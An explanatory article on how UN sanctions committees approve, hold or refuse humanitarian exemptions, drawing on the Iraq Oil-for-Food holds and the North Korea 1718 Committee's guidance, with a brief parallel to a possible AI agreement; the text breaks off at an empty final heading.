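# Humanitarian exemptions from UN sanctions: committee holds, Resolution 2664 and the lessons for an AI agreement

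## How a UN sanctions committee approves, refuses or holds an exemption

The UN Security Council, which has 15 members, imposes sanctions on countries, armed groups and named individuals, and every UN member state must enforce them. Some sanctions ban arms sales or travel. Others freeze assets or ban trade in whole classes of goods, and these can unintentionally block relief work. For example, a ban on machinery can cover a pump for a village well, and a clinic may be unable to pay a supplier whose account is at a blacklisted bank. The Council can allow such work by making aid organisations apply for permission for each project, or by writing the permission into the sanctions themselves. For decades it relied mostly on applications, and any one member could delay an application for months. Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022, ended the need to apply for most humanitarian work under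 asset freezes but left trade bans unchanged. An international agreement to restrict advanced AI would have to allow harmless computing and research, so its drafters would face a similar choice.

### Fifteen members, each with a block

The Council usually creates a sanctions committee to run each set of sanctions, using its power under Article 29 of the UN Charter to set up subsidiary organs. The same 15 states sit on the committee as on the Council. The committee for North Korea was created on 14 October 2006 and is called the 1718 Committee, after the resolution that created it. According to the UN Security Council's web page on the committee, it follows up reports of violations, adds names to the sanctions list and rules on requests for exemptions, and it decides by consensus.

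Consensus means that a decision passes only if no member objects, so one member can block a decision that the other 14 support.

In the Council itself, a resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. The ten elected members serve for two years and have no veto, so a resolution can pass even if one of them votes against it. On a sanctions committee, an elected member's objection counts as much as a permanent member's, so in 2024 Malta could have stopped a shipment of aid to North Korea as easily as the United States could.

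A veto is also public. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts, the investigators who assisted the 1718 Committee. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, gives the date and the number of the draft in its *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024). Committees normally meet behind closed doors and settle much of their business in writing, so the public often learns of a block there only from diplomats who talk to journalists.

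Each committee writes its own procedure, and Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006) found no uniform rules. The 1718 Committee first adopted guidelines in June 2007 (United Nations, *Security Council 1718 Committee Adopts Guidelines*, 2007). Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) gives its deadlines and its limits on holds. The committee for Haiti has the same time limits, and its *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (UN Security Council, 2023) describe the steps in more detail.

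If consultations fail to produce consensus, the chair of the Haiti committee may refer the matter to the Council. This restores some of the permanent members' advantage, because nine votes there could override an elected member's objection, while a permanent member could use its veto.

### One request, from letter to decision

On 20 February 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote to the 1718 Committee for permission to send tents and infrared thermometers to North Korea, whose health ministry had asked for help. The request covered 62 tents and 175 thermometers, according to NK News' *WHO, UNICEF receive approval to send disaster and vaccine aid*.

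As a UN agency, WHO could submit its request directly. A charity new to the process would normally go through a government, or failing that through the UN's senior official for North Korea. The UN Security Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7* (2018) is the committee's guidance for applicants, which it last revised in June 2023. Under this guidance, a request should list every item with its quantity and approximate value, the shipping route, the parties involved and the measures against diversion, meaning the use of aid by a sanctioned party or for a prohibited purpose.

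The chair then circulates the request to the other members. *Administrative delineation of correspondence agreed by ten sanctions committee Chairs* (Sievers and Daws, 2016) explains that, across the committees, chairs usually send out whatever needs a decision, while UN staff send out material for information, including the lists of pending matters. The chair is an ambassador from one of the Council's members, and the post can be vacant. In 2025 the Council did not settle the year's appointments until May.

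Under the no-objection procedure, members have five working days from the date a request is circulated to object in writing. The period can be shorter in urgent cases, though it is usually at least two working days. If no member objects, the committee approves the request. No member has to speak in favour of it, which helps applicants whose projects are of little interest to members.

If a member objects, the request stops and the chair looks for a compromise. A member that is not ready to object can place a hold, which is formally a request for more time. The matter then becomes "pending", and under the Haiti rules any other member may add a hold. The committee cannot approve the request until every member with a hold lifts it or the time limit expires. A hold has the same immediate effect as an objection, because the aid organisation cannot move the goods in either case.

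The committee approved WHO's exemption in a letter dated 1 April 2024 (UN Security Council, 2024). Approval normally lasts nine months, and WHO's ran until 1 January 2025. The committee publishes the letter and the list of permitted goods so that customs officers, banks and suppliers can check them.

Forty-one days passed between the two letters, although the nominal period is five working days. An outsider cannot tell why. The request may have sat in a queue before the chair circulated it, or a member may have asked questions or placed a hold. The committee publishes approvals on its website but sends the lists of holds to its members.

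### How long a hold can last

A hold in the 1718 Committee should not normally last more than six months, but the member that placed it can ask for up to three more in "extraordinary circumstances". The same limits apply in the Haiti committee and in the ISIL and Al-Qaida committee, which sets them out in its *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023). In both, a request still pending at the end counts as approved unless a member has objected by then. The 1718 Committee probably applies the same default, since its time limits match.

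The deadline gives applicants limited protection, because a member with a hold can turn it into an objection on the last day. The member must choose between giving way and refusing outright, and refusing does it little harm if the refusal stays private. Still, some governments would rather delay a hospital project than go on record, even among colleagues, as having blocked it, and a deadline may have some effect on them. The Haiti and ISIL guidelines also cancel a member's hold when the member leaves the committee, but this can affect only elected members, since the permanent five do not leave.

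On 5 December 2025 the United States asked the 1718 Committee to add seven ships to its sanctions list, a kind of request that follows the same procedure as an exemption request. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), it "seems" that China and Russia placed a hold until mid-June. That is apparently the full six months allowed, since the five working days for considering the request ended on 12 December and six months after that is 12 June. The United States has reportedly used the same power to delay aid. Seventeen aid projects for North Korea waited about nine months from the first half of 2025 because Washington opposed them, according to Asia Economy, a South Korean newspaper. Nine months is also the longest that a hold can run, though the match may be a coincidence.

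Whether a member must explain a hold depends on the committee. In the ISIL and Al-Qaida committee, a member that places a hold must give its reasons and report after three months on its progress in resolving the matter, and UN staff circulate a list of holds every month. The Haiti guidelines let the member ask for more information but do not require it to give reasons. Security Council Report's summary of the 1718 rules mentions no such requirement either. Reasons matter to an aid organisation nearly as much as the time limit, because if it learns that the objection is to one model of generator, it can substitute another.

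### Asset freezes and trade bans

What an organisation needs permission for depends on the type of sanction. Two types matter most for aid, and people often run them together.

An asset freeze follows a name. It blocks the property of people and organisations that the Council or a committee has designated, meaning placed on a sanctions list, and it forbids everyone else to provide them with funds or economic resources. In August 2017, for example, the Council designated North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. From then on a payment through that bank could breach the freeze, while the same payment through a bank with no link to a designated party would not. At the end of 2018 the North Korea list held 80 individuals and 75 entities. (The freeze also reaches state and party bodies that a government links to the weapons programmes, and anyone acting for a designated party, so the list is not quite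 its outer edge.)

A trade ban, which UN documents call a "sectoral measure", applies to goods regardless of who receives them. Since December 2017, states have had to prevent the supply to North Korea of all industrial machinery, transport vehicles, iron, steel and other metals. Even WHO, a UN agency, therefore needed the committee's permission to import three vehicles for the exclusive use of its own country office. The UN Security Council's *Humanitarian Exemption Requests* lists this case among the approvals.

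It follows that lifting an asset freeze for aid work does nothing for an organisation whose difficulty is the truck itself.

### Case-by-case and standing exemptions

WHO's permissions for the tents and the vehicles were case-by-case exemptions, in which the committee decides on one applicant's request for one set of goods. A standing exemption permits a class of activity in advance. Resolution 2371 (2017), which designated the Foreign Trade Bank, contains one. Under paragraph 26, the freeze does not apply to transactions with the bank that are only for running diplomatic missions or for humanitarian work that the UN carries out or coordinates. An organisation that meets those terms does not need to apply to the committee, so there is no request for the chair to circulate or for a member to put on hold. Resolution 2664 creates a standing exemption from asset freezes across UN sanctions.

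A middle route applies when a government wants to release frozen money for a designated person's basic expenses, such as food, rent or medicine. The government notifies the 1718 Committee and, according to the UN Security Council's page on the freeze, hears back after five working days if the committee has taken no negative decision. Read literally alongside the consensus rule, this means all 15 members must agree to stop the payment, whereas a single member can block an ordinary exemption request.

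UN documents use "exception" and "exemption" inconsistently. The Haiti guidelines mostly reserve "exception" for what the rules already allow and "exemption" for what the committee must approve, and the 1718 Committee's guidance for aid organisations makes the same distinction. But the 1718 Committee's web page lists the permission for the Foreign Trade Bank as an "exemption", although it needs no approval. So does its annual report, the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018), which puts every kind of permission under that heading. Lawyers and aid organisations also write "carve-out", usually for a permission that needs no application. From here on, "standing exemption" means a permission given in advance and "case-by-case exemption" means one that a committee has to grant.

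### Why make anyone ask first

The main argument for prior review is that it helps prevent diversion. A vehicle that brings vaccines to a county hospital can also carry soldiers, and no committee can recover it once it has crossed the border. Prior review lets 15 governments, some with intelligence services that watch North Korea closely, check the model numbers and recipients while changes are still possible. It also makes the applicant work out how it will monitor the goods. If the committee approves the exemption, a nervous bank or customs office can look up the approval letter, whereas an organisation relying on a standing exemption has to persuade the bank that its project fits the wording.

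The argument against review is that it delays work that is mostly urgent and lawful in purpose. In 2018, relief organisations complained that the trade and banking measures on North Korea created bureaucratic obstacles and held up vital supplies, as AFP reported in Firstpost's *UN Security Council backs moves to unblock humanitarian aid to North Korea*. Even after the committee approves an exemption, each country that the goods or money pass through may require its own licence. The High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, in a passage reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, records the view that unexplained refusals under arms embargoes frustrate the affected states and weaken political support for sanctions as a whole.

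Much of the complaint is about a single member's power to stop a request without giving a reason, which review does not require. A committee could examine every shipment and decide by majority, require members to explain their objections, or approve a request unless most members opposed it. The diversion argument supports checking the list of goods, but it gives much less support to holds that no one has to explain, because an applicant who is never told the concern cannot tighten its safeguards to address it.

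It is hard to say how much diversion the reviews have prevented. By 1 April 2024 the 1718 Committee had approved 101 humanitarian requests under the procedure that WHO used, but it gives no matching count of those it refused or held. Without that count, we can't tell from the approvals whether the committee screened out dangerous projects or mostly delayed harmless ones.

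## Iraq, 1990 to 2003: held contracts and the switch to a list of restricted goods

UN staff published a count of held requests for Iraq almost every week. The value of the contracts on hold rose from about $0.7 billion in October 1999 to more than $5 billion in early 2002. In those years the Council tried two ways of getting civilian goods past its sanctions committee, based on opposite principles.

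On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 661, which banned almost all trade with Iraq and created a sanctions committee to run the ban. At its second meeting, this 661 Committee chose to make every decision by consensus. The minutes do not make clear why, according to *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of the Independent Inquiry Committee, which former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker led for the UN.

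The Council kept the trade ban in place after the 1991 war because it wanted Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes first. Food shortages followed, and in April 1995 the Council offered Iraq the Oil-for-Food Programme. Iraq could sell oil, the buyers would pay into a UN-controlled bank account, and Iraq could spend part of the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq accepted in 1996, and the first goods arrived in March 1997.

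### How the 661 Committee reviewed a contract

Iraq chose its own suppliers. A company selling water pumps, for example, signed a contract with an Iraqi ministry, and the pumps had to be on a distribution plan approved by the UN Secretary-General. The company's government passed the contract to UN staff in New York, who from October 1997 worked in a new Office of the Iraq Programme. They checked the price, the goods and whether the account held enough money, then sent the contract to the committee under a no-objection procedure. Members had two days to object to contracts for food and medicine, and seven days for anything else. After approval the supplier could ship the pumps, and the bank paid once inspectors at the border had certified their arrival.

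Two governments did most of the reviewing. The US mission sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies examined it. Britain put applications through its customs service and its trade and defence ministries. Officials told the Independent Inquiry Committee that the United States placed about 90% of the holds and Britain about 10%. Officials from the Netherlands, Norway and Syria said that their countries never placed any. Outsiders had little chance of learning which government had held which application. According to Hansard (2000), the parliamentary record, a member of the British Parliament asked for the government's position on each decision to buy something other than food and medicine, and the minister Peter Hain answered that there were too many applications to say.

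These holds had no time limit, unlike those in the 1718 Committee today. Any member could delay a contract indefinitely, according to *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*, an article in the Middle East business magazine MEED.

### What the United States held, and why

The usual reason for a hold was "dual use", meaning that a civilian product could also serve a military purpose. In Resolution 1051 of 1996, the Council had agreed on a list of dual-use goods that weapons inspectors would monitor after delivery. But the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and could no longer check where such goods ended up. The list included some pumps, depending on their materials. If a contract for pumps did not state the materials, the United States held it until the supplier did.

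On 24 March 2000 the Council debated the holds in public, and the US representative, James Cunningham, gave a breakdown. It is in the record of the debate, the UN Security Council's *4120th Meeting* (2000). The United States then had about 1,000 contracts on hold, out of more than 10,000 that the UN had received:

- More than a third were waiting for information from the supplier.
- Nearly 400 raised dual-use concerns.
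- For 339, the supplier had sent more information and American officials had not yet reviewed it.
- 166 involved companies that Washington linked to breaches of the sanctions.
- 55 were for a refinery whose products Iraq smuggled abroad, 14 were for an oil terminal that the Council had not authorised, and 16 had irregular payment terms.

These add up to roughly 1,300, so some contracts must have had more than one problem. The 339 are the most awkward for the US case, as Cunningham admitted. He said staffing had not kept pace with the number of contracts or a new target of reviewing each one within two days. A shorter deadline can evidently produce more holds, since a government that has not finished reading a contract will hold it to be safe.

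Contracts for food and medicine were rarely held. France's ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, told the same meeting that holds covered more than half of the contracts in sectors such as electricity and water and, in one six-month phase, all telecommunications contracts. His Chinese colleague, Wang Yingfan, described an order for water pipes that a Chinese company had submitted in 1998. It was still on hold after the drought of 1999, he said, merely because it included pipe cutters. A member that objected to one item had to hold the whole shipment, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office.

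### The number and value of held contracts

The table shows the holds from 1999 to 2002. The first figure, from the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (1999), covers only spare parts for the oil industry. Wang gave the next two in the March 2000 debate. The February and May 2001 figures come from a UN briefing and a UN press statement, and the December figure comes from the UN's *Weekly Update* (2001). The last figure is from UN News' *Iraq* and probably dates from early 2002.

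| Date | Contracts on hold | Value |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 (oil parts only) | 115 | $45 million |
| October 1999 | 572 | about $700 million |
| March 2000 | over 1,150 | over $1.7 billion |
| February 2001 | 1,662 | $3.33 billion |
| May 2001 | 1,651 | $3.7 billion |
| December 2001 | 1,587 | $4.51 billion |
| Early 2002 | not given | $5.32 billion |

Part of the rise came from the programme's growth, because the Council removed the ceiling on Iraq's oil sales in December 1999 and Iraq could then order more. But the committee was also holding a larger share of the contracts sent to it. That share rose from 10.6% in July 2000 to 16.6% in February 2001, according to figures that a member of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, a British group, compiled from UN reports. During 2001 the number of held contracts fell slightly, but their total value kept climbing because the average held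 contract grew from about $2 million in February to well over $2.5 million in December. In the first week of December the committee released six contracts and held 53 new ones, including an order for water tankers worth over $27 million.

Benon Sevan, who ran the Office of the Iraq Programme, complained repeatedly about the holds. In April 2000 he told the committee that visitors to his office would notice "heavy piles" of envelopes with copies of applications (*Briefing by Benon Sevan, Executive Director of the Iraq Programme*, 2000). The Volcker inquiry later concluded that Sevan had secretly made nearly $150,000 from Iraqi oil deals, so he was not a neutral witness. His office's counts are more reliable than his descriptions, and both critics and defenders of the holds used its work.

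### Joy Gordon's criticism and the American defence

The American philosopher Joy Gordon made perhaps the harshest case against the holds. Her November 2002 essay *Cool War* accused the United States of having "consistently thwarted Iraq from satisfying its most basic humanitarian needs". In her view, it used sanctions as a deadly weapon and cited security concerns that UN weapons inspectors did not always support. Her book *Invisible War* puts part of the blame on the American definition of dual use, which brought even water pipes, laundry detergent and child vaccines under suspicion. In a 2010 statement for the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Sanctions*, she also alleged that American pressure was meant to ensure that Iraq could not rebuild.

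Cunningham defended the holds in 2000 by saying that about 90% of the goods requested had been approved, that experts decided on technical grounds, and that politics played no role. He blamed many of the holds on suppliers' careless paperwork and complained that other governments were approving goods on the Council's own dual-use list, apparently without much scrutiny. British officials told the Volcker inquiry that they weighed the risk of weapons use against the humanitarian effect of each hold.

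The 90% figure was accurate enough, but it was an average that included food and medicine. In some sectors, such as electricity, more than half of the contracts were on hold. The figure also counted goods that were useless on their own. Wang said Iraq had permission to import generators worth hundreds of millions of dollars but not the cables to connect them.

Suppliers were to blame for some of the delay, but less than Cunningham implied. In December 2001 the UN separated out the contracts held for more than 60 days. Suppliers had not sent the information in 142 cases, worth $246 million. In another 340 cases, worth $1.1 billion, they had sent it but the government that had placed the hold had not decided.

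Politics probably played a role in decisions about holds. On 1 June 2001 the United States released 410 held contracts worth $703.5 million. Many were with Russian companies, and at about the same time Russia dropped its opposition to a one-month extension of the programme. This looks like a deal, since 410 technical reviews are unlikely to have all finished on the same day.

Gordon's account is weakest on diversion. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that senior Iraqi officials frequently told civilian ministries to buy goods for the military and the intelligence services, most often vehicles, especially trucks. Trucks were also among the goods newly on hold in the second half of 2001, according to UN News' *Iraq exports $265 million worth of petroleum under UN 'oil-for-food' scheme*. So some of the holds that looked most petty may have been among the best justified. Her charge that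 the holds kept Iraq from meeting basic needs also fits water and electricity much better than food. According to UN figures in the GAO report, the average diet rose from about 1,275 calories a day in 1996 to 2,229 at the end of 2001, while the holds grew enormously.

Even so, the reviews covered only goods bought through the programme. GAO estimated that between 1997 and 2001 Iraq earned $6.6 billion outside it, from smuggled oil and from illegal charges on its oil buyers and suppliers. Iraq could spend that money on goods the committee never saw, and the UN's monitors at the border had no authority to check them. The reviewers also missed much of the corruption in the contracts they read. UN staff had flagged 70 contracts to the committee as possibly overpriced, a common sign of a kickback. The United States held 33 of them, but only one because of its price.

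Members could sometimes use holds to address a problem when the committee could not agree on a remedy, as with the illegal surcharges on Iraqi oil. From autumn 2001 the United States and Britain withheld approval of Iraq's monthly oil price until the end of the month, and then accepted only a price that matched the market. This left buyers little margin from which to pay the surcharges, and Iraq gave them up in September 2002.

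On these figures the holds were excessive, especially on infrastructure, and bargaining probably decided when some of them ended. But the figures cannot establish the purpose Gordon alleges. Officials who dealt with the holds disagreed about their purpose. One Dutch official suspected that Washington wanted regime change, while a Portuguese official saw no malice and thought the two governments held so much because only they had the staff to read the contracts.

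### Resolution 1284: lists of approved goods

The Council first tried to reduce the holds with Resolution 1284, adopted on 17 December 1999 with four abstentions. The Council told the committee to approve lists of humanitarian goods proposed by the Secretary-General. UN staff could then approve contracts that contained only listed goods, as long as they notified the committee. Diplomats called this whitelist the "green list", and aid organisations later sought a similar one for North Korea. Goods on the 1996 dual-use list still had to go to the committee.

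The committee had to agree on the lists by consensus, so a single member could now hold up a list as well as a contract. In the March 2000 debate, more than three months after the resolution, Levitte said the arrangement for food, medicine, agriculture and education could finally start because members had lifted their holds the day before.

The lists removed much of the committee's routine work, but the value of the held contracts tripled over the next two years. It might have risen further without the lists. They mostly covered goods that few governments worried about, and left out the power cables, telephone exchanges and trucks that made up much of the backlog. Goods not on a list stayed barred until the committee approved them, and the committee continued to review most contracts.

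### Resolution 1409: a list of restricted goods

In November 2001 the Council approved a draft of a different kind of list, the Goods Review List, and set a deadline of 30 May 2002 for putting it into effect, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months* (2001). It adopted a revised version in Resolution 1409 on 14 May 2002. The vote was unanimous, although Syria expressed strong reservations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002). The revised 332-page list named the dual-use goods that still needed the committee's approval. UN staff could approve everything else except military goods, which remained banned.

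| | Civilian goods on the list | Civilian goods not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1284 (1999) | UN staff approve | The committee decides, and any member can place a hold |
| Resolution 1409 (2002) | The committee decides, and any member can place a hold | UN staff approve |

Resolution 1409 changed the default from "barred unless approved" to "allowed unless listed". The change mattered most for products that nobody had thought of when writing the list, such as a new model of water filter. Under Resolution 1284, the filter went to the committee, where one government could block it without proving anything, whereas Resolution 1409 allowed it automatically. A government that wanted to restrict a product now had to describe it in advance and get it onto the list, and a supplier could check the list before signing a contract.

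The reviewers changed as well. The Office of the Iraq Programme had ten working days to register an application, and could ask the supplier for missing details. It then sent the application to experts at two inspection bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), who compared the goods with the list. The Office approved the contract if they found nothing listed. Otherwise the committee had to decide on the listed item, but it could now do so without stopping the rest of the shipment. Under these rules, the Chinese pipes could have gone ahead without the pipe cutters, even if the cutters had been on the list.

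A harmful product could get through because the drafters of the list had overlooked it. Resolution 1409 only partly addressed this danger. Members could ask for copies of approved contracts. They could not stop those contracts, but they could object in principle and so prevent similar ones later. The Council could also change the list, and did so in December 2002 with Resolution 1454. One delegate objected to further restrictions on the "pretext" of dual use, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002). Because changing the list required a Council resolution, a government acting alone could no longer restrict a new product, as it previously could with a hold.

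### What happened to the backlog

Resolution 1409 also told the Office of the Iraq Programme to put most of the held contracts through the new procedure, except those held because they contained goods on the 1996 dual-use list. The procedure took effect on 15 July 2002. The first batch released was worth just over $7 million, according to UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002). The experts found no listed items in it, and the approvals were automatic. A UN official later told the Volcker inquiry that many more releases followed. The releases do not show that the original holds were groundless, because the most sensitive contracts had been left out from the start and the first batch was a tiny part of the $5 billion on hold.

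Release from hold did not guarantee delivery either, because the programme was short of money. In April 2002 Iraq stopped exporting oil for several weeks in protest at Israel's military operations in Palestinian areas. The stoppage cost the programme an estimated $1.3 billion. By then approved contracts exceeded the money in the account by $1.6 billion, according to GAO, and nearly 700 of them were for humanitarian supplies. A contract released from hold that summer could therefore still have to wait for payment. The new procedure had been running for eight months when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, and the Council ended the economic sanctions that May.

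## North Korea, 2017 to 2020: the trade bans and the 2018 guidance on exemptions

The Council turned away from total embargoes because of the damage in Iraq. *Sanctions Against North Korea and Humanitarian Exemptions* (Do, 2018) notes that since 1994 the Council has aimed every new set of sanctions at particular people, groups, regions or sectors, but warns that bans on key sectors can do nearly as much harm as a total embargo. The trade bans on North Korea are an example. The Council imposed the widest of them on 22 December 2017, in response to a ballistic missile launch the month before.

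### Paragraph 7: a ban by customs code

Paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* forbids the supply to North Korea of "all industrial machinery", transport vehicles, iron, steel and other metals. It defines these goods by their codes in the Harmonized System, which customs services worldwide use to classify traded goods. The first two digits of a code give the chapter. Machinery and electrical equipment are in chapters 84 and 85, vehicles in 86 to 89, and metals and metal articles in 72 to 83.

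Chapters 84 and 85 cover almost every machine and electrical device, including a village pump, whoever uses it. Although the ban uses the word "industrial", aid organisations have treated the code as decisive. WHO, for example, asked for permission to import IT equipment for its own office in Pyongyang.

The table shows how the ban applies to some ordinary aid goods. The codes for the pump, tractor, plastic pipe and cement come from a request by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that the UN Security Council 1718 Committee (2022) approved.

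| Item | Customs code | Banned by paragraph 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Water pump | 8413 | Yes, as machinery |
| Two-wheeled tractor | 8701 | Yes, as a vehicle |
| Wheelchair | 8713 | Yes, as a vehicle |
| Steel pipe | Chapter 73 | Yes, as metal |
| Nail clippers | Chapter 82 | Yes, as metal |
| Plastic water pipe | 3917 | No |
| Cement | 2523 | No |
| Crutches | 9021 | No |

A clinic in North Korea needs the committee's permission to import a wheelchair, which is in the same customs chapter as lorries and tanks, but it can import crutches freely because they count as medical appliances. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action in Sanctions Regimes* (Debarre, 2019) reports that one organisation had to remove nail clippers from hundreds of hygiene kits before the kits could enter the country, though it later got an exemption.

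A ban written this way is easier to apply because exporters already declare a customs code for each shipment. An officer in a Chinese border town can check the code without judging what a machine is for. A rule against "machinery useful to the army" would leave that judgment to thousands of officials and to exporters who stand to gain from the sale.

The drawback is that the codes don't distinguish products by how dangerous they are. In Iraq, the Goods Review List of 2002 ran to 332 pages because its drafters tried to describe the particular goods that worried them. Paragraph 7 covers 17 of the 96 chapters in the customs code in a single sentence. Under both, goods are formally allowed unless listed. That helped Iraqi importers because their list was fairly specific, but it does little for an aid organisation when the list includes every kind of pump.

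The Council did write some standing permissions into Resolution 2397. Paragraph 7 exempts spare parts needed to keep North Korea's civilian passenger aircraft safe, and names eight aircraft types. Airlines can therefore import these parts without asking for approval, whereas importing a water pump for a village requires the consent of 15 governments. The resolution also allows up to 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum a year without approval. Suppliers of refined petroleum must report their deliveries every 30 days, and the fuel must be for civilian livelihoods and have no link to the weapons programmes.

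An annual ceiling limits the damage from diversion, because the army could take no more than the quota even if it took every barrel. The Council could have set a similar ceiling for the pumps or tractors that aid organisations bring in, but it chose to have the committee examine each request.

### Paragraph 25: permission for any activity, one case at a time

Paragraph 25 begins by stating that the sanctions "are not intended to have adverse humanitarian consequences" for civilians, or to restrict aid and economic activities "that are not prohibited". This assurance adds nothing for a shipment of rice, which was never prohibited, and does not cover a shipment of pumps, which paragraph 7 prohibits.

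The committee "may" exempt "any activity" from the sanctions "on a case-by-case basis" if it finds that aid organisations need the exemption for their work in North Korea, or that the exemption serves another purpose consistent with the resolutions' aims. The power is broad in that it covers every measure in ten resolutions, starting with the first sanctions in 2006, so an organisation that needs both a banned vehicle and a banned service can ask for both at once.

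Paragraph 25 is narrow in other respects. The word "may" lets the committee refuse a request that meets the test. Any one of the committee's 15 governments can also block a request because it thinks the goods are unnecessary. The words "case-by-case" make it hard to see how the committee could use the paragraph to approve, say, all water pumps for all aid organisations, which only the Council could clearly do.

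Two weeks before the resolution, in a statement published by the United Nations, the committee had already called on aid organisations to engage with it "proactively" to seek exemptions. But they had little idea what to send or to whom, and some were unsure whether they needed permission at all. During 2018 several UN bodies wrote to ask whether their planned work in North Korea would break the sanctions. According to the committee's Dutch chair, van Oosterom (2018), in *Letter dated 21 December 2018 from the Chair of the Security Council*, it answered some of them by recalling the obligations in the resolutions. This would have been little help to an organisation that had written because it found the resolutions unclear.

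### The guidance of August 2018

In July 2018 the United States proposed written instructions for applicants, while resisting calls from Russia and China to ease the sanctions. It gave up very little by doing so. Arab News' *UN moves to unblock humanitarian aid to North Korea* (2018) quotes a Dutch official, speaking for the committee's chair, who said the change was "about easing the process, not about easing the sanctions". An American official said that requests would still go through a detailed review and that "only critical, life-saving" work would continue. That standard is stricter than paragraph 25, which requires an exemption to be necessary for an organisation's work and does not mention saving lives. Irrigation pipe, for example, would meet paragraph 25's standard more easily than the American official's.

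After weeks of negotiation, the committee adopted the guidance on 6 August 2018. None of its 15 members had objected by that afternoon's deadline, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.N. adopts guidelines aimed at speeding aid to North Korea*. The committee approves aid requests in the same way.

The guidance lists ten things that a request should contain, which Do sets out in full. The applicant describes the aid, names the recipients, explains how it chose them and says why it needs an exemption. It specifies the goods and services, with their quantities and purposes, and an annex lists every item. It also gives the planned dates, the route and ports, the parties to the transfer and the payments involved, and explains how it will make sure that the goods are used as stated.

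All this is formally a recommendation, but incomplete requests lead to questions. The committee's secretary, a UN official, forwards a charity's direct application only if it covers all ten points.

A charity has three ways to apply:

- **Through a government.** This is the normal route, because the resolutions bind states and the committee therefore expects states to ask.
- **Through the UN Resident Coordinator for North Korea**, the UN's senior official for the country, if no government is able to submit the request.
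- **Directly to the committee's secretary**, if neither of these can. The charity must have delivered aid before, in North Korea or elsewhere, or have official recognition in its own country.

UN agencies, the two international Red Cross bodies and the International Olympic Committee could apply directly to the committee from the start. Other organisations normally had to apply through a government, which might review the request before the committee did. This also made charities dependent on a government's goodwill. Debarre points out that such close dealings with states make it harder for aid organisations to be, or appear, neutral.

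Under the 2018 text, an exemption normally lasted six months, and the committee advised organisations to apply about every six months. It also wanted them to combine their shipments. In a letter to the UN children's agency, UNICEF, the UN Security Council 1718 Committee (2020) asked for the goods to travel "once together or in a consolidated manner", to make shipping and customs clearance more efficient. Fewer shipments mean fewer inspections, but combining them can cause delays. UNICEF was buying oxygen concentrators in Denmark, ventilators in the Netherlands or Germany and generators in China, and if these must travel together, the whole shipment has to wait for the slowest supplier.

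An applicant can ask the committee to leave sensitive details, or even the applicant's name, out of the published approval letter. The letters are published largely so that outsiders can verify exemptions, and the committee warns that these omissions may prevent them from doing so.

Do considers the guidance more detailed than its equivalents for other UN sanctions and thinks aid organisations should see it as helpful. But Do also reports an old objection to formal exemptions, that they lead people to believe no aid can move without written approval. FAO's 2022 request gives this objection some support. Three of its eight items (the cement, the plastic pipe and some plastic sheeting) were not under any UN restriction, but FAO included them, saying this would ease customs clearance at the Chinese border. If customs officers clear goods more readily when an approval letter lists them, they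 may well become more suspicious of goods without a letter.

### The revision of November 2020

The committee revised the guidance on 30 November 2020, in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. (It did so again in June 2023.) The main differences are these:

| | 2018 text | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Six months | Nine months, or longer for a good reason |
| Shipments | Combined, ideally into one | Up to three per project every nine months |
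| Direct application | UN agencies, Red Cross bodies and the Olympic committee; others as a last resort | Also groups with two exemptions in the past 18 months, and anyone responding to an emergency |
| Speed | A general promise to be quick | Faster handling of emergencies, extensions and changes |
| Detail about goods | Quantities and specifications | Also approximate value and, where possible, make, model and manufacturer |

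The longer validity brought the rules closer to what the committee was already doing. In June 2020 it had given UNICEF a year instead of six months (Lester 2020, *UNICEF granted 1 year UN sanctions exemption for N Korea aid*). In July it gave UNICEF another twelve months for the oxygen and ventilator order. It approved that request three days after the date of UNICEF's letter, which shows that the committee could act fast when every member wanted it to.

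Even nine months was often too short, because the pandemic disrupted shipping for years. The UN Security Council's list of approvals shows that WHO received an exemption for its three office vehicles in September 2019 and, after extensions, held it until September 2024. Christian Friends of Korea, an American charity that treats tuberculosis and hepatitis, had an exemption that ran from August 2019 to December 2024. Organisations must request each extension separately and should do so at least ten business days before the current exemption expires.

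Direct application was probably the most valuable change for experienced charities, because they no longer had to wait for a government to forward their papers, though they still had to follow their own country's rules. The test of experience is also strange because it counts recent exemptions, so a charity that has worked in North Korea for 20 years but needs one exemption every two years never qualifies.

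The committee described the revision as a simplification in the United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Approves Updates to Notice on Exemption Procedure* (2020). The revision added two optional templates and a way for applicants to learn from earlier successful requests, and it asked governments to tell charities how long they would need to forward an application. But the change in the last row of the table makes applying more complicated. The more an applicant has to specify, the more a member can query, and the more likely the applicant is to need a second approval when a supplier changes a model.

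### Deadlines, holds and consent

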